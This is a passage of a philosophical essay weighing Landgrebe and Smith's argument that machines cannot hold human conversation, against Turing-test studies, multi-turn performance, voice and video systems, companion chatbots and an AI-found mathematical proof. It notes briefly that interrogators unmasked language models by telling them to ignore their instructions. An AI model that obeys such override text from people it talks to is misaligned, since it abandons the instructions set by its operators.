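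The interrogators' questions also bear on the claim that a machine needs a life to talk about. In 61 per cent of games, interrogators made small talk about things like daily activities or work. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine, possibly because, as Jones and Bergen point out, the models had read a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions. These are good ways to identify a language model but have little to do with the difficulties Landgrebe and Smith described.

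A test in Finland addressed some of the doubts about the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and had it write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. Each judge sent written questions to a person and the model, and saw both answers together. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

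The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them more than any other kind of clue. They did better with questions about the respondent's memories, feelings and tastes. The experiment was small, so although the judges' average score was 0.03 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the data are compatible with a true score of up to about 0.36. Segersven and Henttonen also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

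Judges do better in some other settings. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers in which a language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Landgrebe and Smith would expect this sort of failure, and it suggests that expert judges may notice gaps that students and paid volunteers miss. In a study of group discussions, people picked out the human discussion 61 per cent of the time (*The Collective Turing Test*, 2025). *Who are you?* (2026) describes a larger online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

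Language models trained on text of all kinds have held short typed conversations that people could not reliably tell from human ones. They did so without a representative sample of conversations or a record of how the speakers interpreted each other, which developers may never have. The conclusion that Landgrebe and Smith drew from the lack of such data is therefore wrong for short typed conversation.

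### Pronouns and consistency

The salmon sentences from 2019 are puzzles called Winograd schemas. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or because "it" is too small, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough to solve the puzzle.

GPT-2 solved about 70 per cent of a standard set of Winograd schemas, puzzles in which interpreting a pronoun requires some knowledge of the world. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith took GPT-2's poor score on factual questions from the same OpenAI paper that reported this result, but did not mention it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues record in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that several systems had passed 90 per cent by 2019. Some of that success may have come from shortcuts in the wording of the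 puzzles. Even so, such pronouns are no longer a good example of something a machine can't interpret.

A model that scores above 90 per cent still makes some mistakes, and they matter more in a long conversation than in a short one. If a model replied sensibly 97 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would have only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 50 replies without a mistake. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and correct them, so a fair test of conversation would also have to measure how well a machine does this.

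### How much of the demanding test anyone has tried

Landgrebe and Smith's demanding test is a spoken, face-to-face conversation of any length, in which the machine does more than react and the human makes no special effort. The Turing tests above did not check most of these conditions. An interrogator trying to catch a machine makes a special effort of a different kind, so even a perfect score would not show that the machine was easy to talk to.

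In the 15-minute experiment, the number of messages had no effect on how often interrogators were right. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so the games provide little evidence about long conversations. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests by experts in AI or psychology, to future work.

There is evidence that models can have trouble in longer conversations when they have a task to complete. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or bit by bit over several turns. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instructions came bit by bit. The models tended to guess too early what the user wanted, and to stick with the guess when later turns showed it was wrong. People reveal what they want gradually, and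 sometimes work it out only by talking, so this weakness is close to what Landgrebe and Smith had in mind. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, though, and the result is no reason to think later ones can't improve.

The published Turing tests give the machine hardly any chance to show initiative. In Jones and Bergen's experiments the interrogator always sent the first message, and in the experiment in Finland the model only answered questions. A chatbot can send the first message if a developer has a timer or an event start the model. Choosing when to speak, when to change the subject and when to leave someone alone is harder, and none of these experiments measures it. The requirement that a machine do more than react therefore remains untested.

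**Speech.** In conversation people typically answer within about a fifth of a second, often before they could have planned a reply from scratch. In many voice systems, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Tavus, a company that makes conversational video systems, explains in *Griffin*, its October 2026 announcement of a video model, that each stage adds delay and discards information. Its chief executive, Hassaan Raza, complains in the announcement that a user who pauses to think gets interrupted, and so learns to speak in complete thoughts and avoid silences. This is the special effort that Landgrebe and Smith said people make with machines.

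Some newer systems listen and speak at the same time. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues described an early one in *Moshi* (2024). The system models the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams of sound, so it can represent interruptions and overlapping talk, and it responds in about 200 milliseconds. Landgrebe and Smith had written that it was "not conceivable" that anyone could create a mathematical model for interpreting people who interrupt or talk over each other. Moshi shows that a model can represent overlapping speech, but responding quickly does not ensure that the response is good, and a machine still has to work out what a silence means.

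**Faces and gestures.** Griffin also generates a face and responds to the user's expressions. After a one-minute video call, 48 per cent of participants believed they had talked to a real person, compared with at most 2 per cent for earlier systems. This result counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines could never combine words with facial expressions and gestures well enough for an adequate conversation. But a minute gives people little time to disagree, be sarcastic or become upset, which is when reading a face matters most. Participants also judged only one caller, with no real person to compare it with.

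Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared people with 37 AI systems on conversation and five other tasks, using 1,916 human judges. The visual tasks were estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look, none of which requires a machine to judge from someone's face how they have taken a joke.

### Relationships with chatbots

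Landgrebe and Smith predicted that no "sane user" would form a long-term relationship with XiaoIce, but this was doubtful even for the chatbots of the time. For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had become friends with Replika, a companion chatbot. Many had started out of curiosity and came to trust it as they told it more about themselves. They knew it was a program and valued it partly because it didn't judge them.

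Replika's users also reacted strongly when the company removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and some mourned it. In surveys, users reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. Landgrebe and Smith could call such users unusual, but if they dismissed them all as not sane, nothing could refute their forecast.

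It is less clear whether these relationships are good for people. Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and spend less time with other people. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of chat but let them decide how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have used ChatGPT more. Either way, people can become attached to a chatbot that converses much less well than a person.

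## The authors' defence after ChatGPT and the replies to it

In 2024 a journal published a collection of essays about *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, with a reply by Landgrebe and Smith. In it they wrote that ChatGPT had "certainly not" changed anything.

Their reason is that a language model merely computes the most likely sequence of symbols to follow a prompt. They say it doesn't understand the prompt or its own answer, because such models "do not know anything". Landgrebe and Smith compare the things a chatbot writes about to characters in fiction. They cite the philosopher Roman Ingarden, who held that a fictional character has only the qualities the author's sentences supply. If a novel gives no clue to the detective's blood type, there is no fact about what it is. They add that things in a chatbot's answers can also have contradictory qualities.

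Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, gives a fitting example. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview described Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy, merging two men with the same name. But most of what a model writes about Paris, for example, is true of the real city, because people who knew Paris wrote much of the text it learned from. The phrase "most likely" is also inaccurate, because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random and their training favours answers that people prefer.

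Landgrebe and Smith class ChatGPT as narrow AI, like Google Translate, because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material, whereas general AI would have to cope with novel situations. They also say that chatbots "cannot participate in conversations". In their view, a chatbot can react to what a user types but can't keep up a conversation that meets any "psychologically demanding needs". The Replika users who felt closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend are evidence against this.

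Elsewhere in the reply, they say that an intelligent user will know she isn't dealing with a conversation partner "in the fullest (which is to say the human) sense". If only a human can be a full conversation partner, then machines are ruled out by definition, however well they talk, and the mathematics is unnecessary.

### From behaviour to understanding

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and converse. Searle, by contrast, assumes in his Chinese room argument that the man with the rulebook gives perfect answers, and denies only that he understands them.

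A common objection to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. The answers are equally good whoever is right, so Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a machine to converse badly. Landgrebe and Smith argued for that separately, in effect by claiming that nobody could ever write the rulebook.

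In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith relied much more on the argument that machines "have no consciousness, and therefore no intentional states", and they criticised judging a computer's intelligence by its output. This position is much closer to Searle's, and no conversation could refute it, because it is compatible with a machine giving perfect answers.

Landgrebe and Smith have not given up the older claim. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, a conference paper from November 2024, Smith (2024) writes that nothing has changed in their arguments and that every human conversation is a complex system. He thinks this is why people who get a chatbot on the phone immediately look for a way to reach a human being. But in the same paper he counts "language production and interpretation", along with chess and Go, among the few intellectual tasks that narrow AI has mastered. In 2019 he and Landgrebe had listed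 interpretation among the "insurmountable hurdles". The second edition of their book still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language", so they presumably think that mastery takes more than producing and interpreting sentences, but Smith has still conceded a lot.

Landgrebe and Smith's best defence is that they never accepted a five-minute typed test. Their own test is much more demanding, and no machine has passed it. With this defence, their claim is still about how machines behave, so a machine could still prove them wrong.

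Some evidence also bears on the claim that models understand nothing, even if conversation can't settle it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a network to find out how it reaches its answers. Beckmann (2025) draws on their findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that models do more than tally which words occur together, and that they form internal structures worth comparing to human conceptual and factual understanding, although they differ profoundly from human minds. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness will not accept a well-organised internal model of the world as a substitute. But Landgrebe and Smith would need to argue for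 that requirement, because the fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't establish it.

### Judging by output

The psychologist Robert West defends the approach that Landgrebe and Smith reject. In *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, West (2024) accepts that they have cogent arguments against emulating the human brain in software, though he doubts that these amount to mathematical proofs. But he thinks AGI can also mean a system whose output, across a wide range of tasks, meets the standards by which we call people intelligent, regardless of how the system produces it.

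Landgrebe and Smith reply that West has picked a definition that allows machines to count as intelligent. But their own definition of AGI also allows this, because it includes any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, and we can only find out whether an AI copes by watching what it does. According to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, Landgrebe faced a similar objection on a podcast. He said that language models produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts, and the host replied that aeroplanes outperform birds without flying like them.

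Rapaport agrees that we judge a machine by its output, but is more cautious about what that output proves. He distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has a friendly chat and doesn't notice or care that the other party is a machine, while an incredulous judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses. He thinks language models pass with the first and fail with the second. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking contest, where the winner is whoever pleased those particular judges. Passing therefore shows how people respond to a machine. Rapaport's main worry is that people will believe the machine's output.

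Rapaport's essay lists 18 abilities that an incredulous judge might look for. He thinks language models lack many of them, such as taking the initiative, caring about truth and keeping track of what the other person believes. He means the list as a set of research goals, although it looks like support for Landgrebe and Smith, and he warns that parts of it may already be out of date. He sees no scientific reason why machines could never do these things.

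### Routine talk and real commitments

Kirill Krinkin, who works on combining human and machine intelligence, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. But he thinks they wrongly treat conversation as a sign of intelligence. In his contribution to the 2024 collection, he predicted that machines would soon win Turing's imitation game as easily as they win at chess. He argues that people often talk on autopilot, recognising the situation, knowing how the exchange should end and taking a familiar route there, as a customer and a clerk do at a ticket counter.

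If Krinkin is right, Smith is wrong to call every conversation a complex system, because a complex speaker can say predictable things. Landgrebe and Smith don't answer this point. In reply to another critic, they even say that most people in all cultures behave in stereotyped ways. They could limit their claim to conversations that aren't routine, such as a quarrel or a confession, but then they would have to accept that machines might handle a good deal of ordinary talk.

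Krinkin proposes a different test, in which a person and a machine must develop new shared concepts while solving a problem that neither could solve alone at the start. This would be harder to pass on autopilot than a test based on small talk.

Jana Sedlakova, a researcher in biomedical ethics who writes about chatbots for psychotherapy, asks whether a chatbot takes part in what philosophers call the space of reasons. She draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment. A speaker who says that a treatment works can be asked why, and other people may rely on the answer. A therapy chatbot that writes "I am proud of you" hasn't committed itself to anything, and Sedlakova concludes that it only seems to take part in the space of reasons.

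This objection fits well with Reinach's account of promising, and it doesn't depend on how fluent the chatbot is. The chatbot lacks the standing to owe anything itself, but its words can still create obligations for someone else, much as a clerk's words can bind an employer. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

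Sedlakova also finds a weakness in the demanding test. In the 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith require that the human make none of the special effort that people "for the moment at least" make with machines. She points out that this effort may fade as people get used to chatbots and adapt how they talk. A machine could then meet the criterion without having improved. To rule this out, judges would have to compare conversations with machines to conversations with people, rather than rely on whether they feel any strain.

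### Skills that nobody can put into words

The blurb for the second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book says that the book applies their arguments to language models, and it describes AI systems as "pieces of mathematics, which cannot think, feel, or will". It also says the book has a new discussion of practical intelligence, based on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. For example, someone can know how to ride a bicycle without knowing any facts about balance.

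Smith's paper gives the example of the two "th" sounds in English, as in "this" and "thing". Speakers choose between them effortlessly, but few notice that they are doing it. Smith also draws on Michael Polanyi, who described how trainee radiologists learn to read X-rays. At first they can't see what the expert is talking about, but as they look and listen, the pictures and the words begin to make sense together. Smith infers that AI based on a "purely rational and discursive" idea of knowledge could not come close to skills like these.

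Smith is probably right about programs that follow written rules. But engineers often use machine learning because they can't write the rules down. A speech program can learn from recordings to pronounce the "th" in "this" and "thing" correctly, without anyone telling it that there are two sounds. Smith also lists reading medical scans among the tasks at which narrow AI has had no success, but hospitals were already using AI to help with that when he wrote.

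The computer scientist Peter Denning also relies on tacit knowledge in his book *Turing's Mistake*, which his publisher summarises in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. He argues that a computer can only process what someone has encoded, and that much of what people know resists encoding, including common sense, performance skills and culture. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense entries over 40 years but still lacked enough background knowledge to make its programs experts. He adds that each conversation depends on assumptions from earlier conversations, which depend on others before them. He concludes that larger language models will never acquire human culture or achieve the aim of the Turing test.

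Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down as a list of facts. Language models get their knowledge differently, by adjusting billions of numbers to fit what people have written. Denning himself says that neural networks will develop a tacit knowledge of their own that humans can't understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that nobody has put into words. It is still unclear how much human tacit knowledge leaves traces in text, sound and video. Some of it seems to, given the Finnish judges who mistook a model's slang for a human's, but the fact that rock climbers noticed a model's unconvincing talk about fear suggests that some is missing.

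Denning also gave a mathematical argument in an earlier article, which Rapaport quotes. There are only countably many programs, meaning they could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are uncountably many functions, so most functions have no program. Denning concludes that there are not enough language models to handle all the functions visible in human interactions. But people have only ever had a finite number of conversations, each of finite length, and a program exists for any finite table of inputs and outputs. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that computers can't master conversation.

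Smith has made one testable prediction about a practical skill, that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the players can see each other. He made it in a November 2025 interview with a professional poker player (Haman 2025, *Why A.I. Will Never Rule The World*; transcript in Kinsella 2025, *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*). He had first said that it didn't matter whether he and Landgrebe believed their claims 100 per cent, because people achieve greatness only through bravery, and "what we say is that it's impossible".

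This needs to be more specific as a test of reading faces, because computers have beaten top professionals at poker without seeing them. Such a program could win at a real table while ignoring everyone's expression, and its opponents would have no face to read. Smith needs to predict that a machine would gain nothing from watching its opponents, or less than a good human player does.

### Whether models only repeat their training

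In their latest statement, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject two arguments for AGI. The first is theoretical and relies partly on the universal approximation theorems. In a standard version, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε > 0, there is a neural network g such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

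Landgrebe and Smith are right that this isn't enough to build AGI. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it or that enough data is available. The argument also uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. Even if true, that principle doesn't specify what program engineers would have to write.

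The second argument is that models keep scoring higher on benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith answer that prominent benchmarks are unreliable, partly because the training data contains test material and developers optimise for the tests. This is a serious problem for fixed sets of questions. It matters less in a Turing test, where a live judge makes up the questions, and it doesn't arise when the task is one that nobody has solved.

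Paul Erdős posed such a problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found grids that do slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

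The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it, and Erdős had guessed the opposite. This contradicts the claim that models only reproduce patterns from their training, unless "patterns" includes methods that can lead to new mathematics. The proof may well combine known techniques, as most human proofs do.

Landgrebe and Smith's general answer to cases like this, from 2024, is that machine learning output can't be genuinely creative because humans are responsible for it, as they were for Cologne Cathedral. But OpenAI's engineers didn't know the proof when they built the model. We don't credit a mathematician's theorems to her teachers, even though she couldn't have proved them without an education.

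Landgrebe and Smith also use Scheler's definition of intelligent behaviour as solving a novel problem suddenly and without trial and error. By this definition, a model that tried many approaches before finding a proof would not count as intelligent, and neither would most mathematicians, who can spend years on failed attempts.

A better answer is that mathematics differs from the "open-ended" environments that Landgrebe and Smith emphasise in 2026. They call such environments non-ergodic. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die 600 times and rolling 600 dice once should both give about 100 sixes. A person's life doesn't repeat like rolls of a die, so data about the past may be a poor guide to the future. Fixed rules also determine whether a proof is right, whereas no rule determines the best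 thing to say to a grieving friend. The Erdős result is therefore strong evidence that models can produce something new, but weak evidence about how well they would handle a surprising turn in a conversation.

### Goals with and without feelings

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines have intentions. In 2019 they cited Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". They took her to mean that a machine would not develop a counterpart of human intentions until people knew how to tell it to. By 2024 they were basing their argument on consciousness instead.

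These claims need different evidence. A system's behaviour is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring some outcome closer, and tries something else when they fail. West described early AI agents that create their own inputs and work through a task in many steps, and such agents are now in everyday use. Suppose one phones a dentist to move an appointment. The receptionist says that Tuesday is full, so the agent asks about Wednesday, checks the user's calendar and accepts a time. It has pursued a goal by talking and changed what it said because of what it heard.

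The user gave the agent that goal, so Landgrebe and Smith could say the intention is the user's. But people also pursue goals that others give them, as receptionists and lawyers do. A conversation in which nobody has set the goal is harder for machines. Mary may start by complaining about her job and realise halfway through that she wants to leave it. A friend notices and stops offering advice about her manager. Researchers could test whether a machine notices such changes and adjusts its own aims.

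People care whether a machine feels any wish to help them, and a user might feel deceived on learning that a sympathetic-sounding machine felt no sympathy. But Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside in 2019, so they can't use a machine's lack of feeling to show that it must say the wrong thing to Mary.
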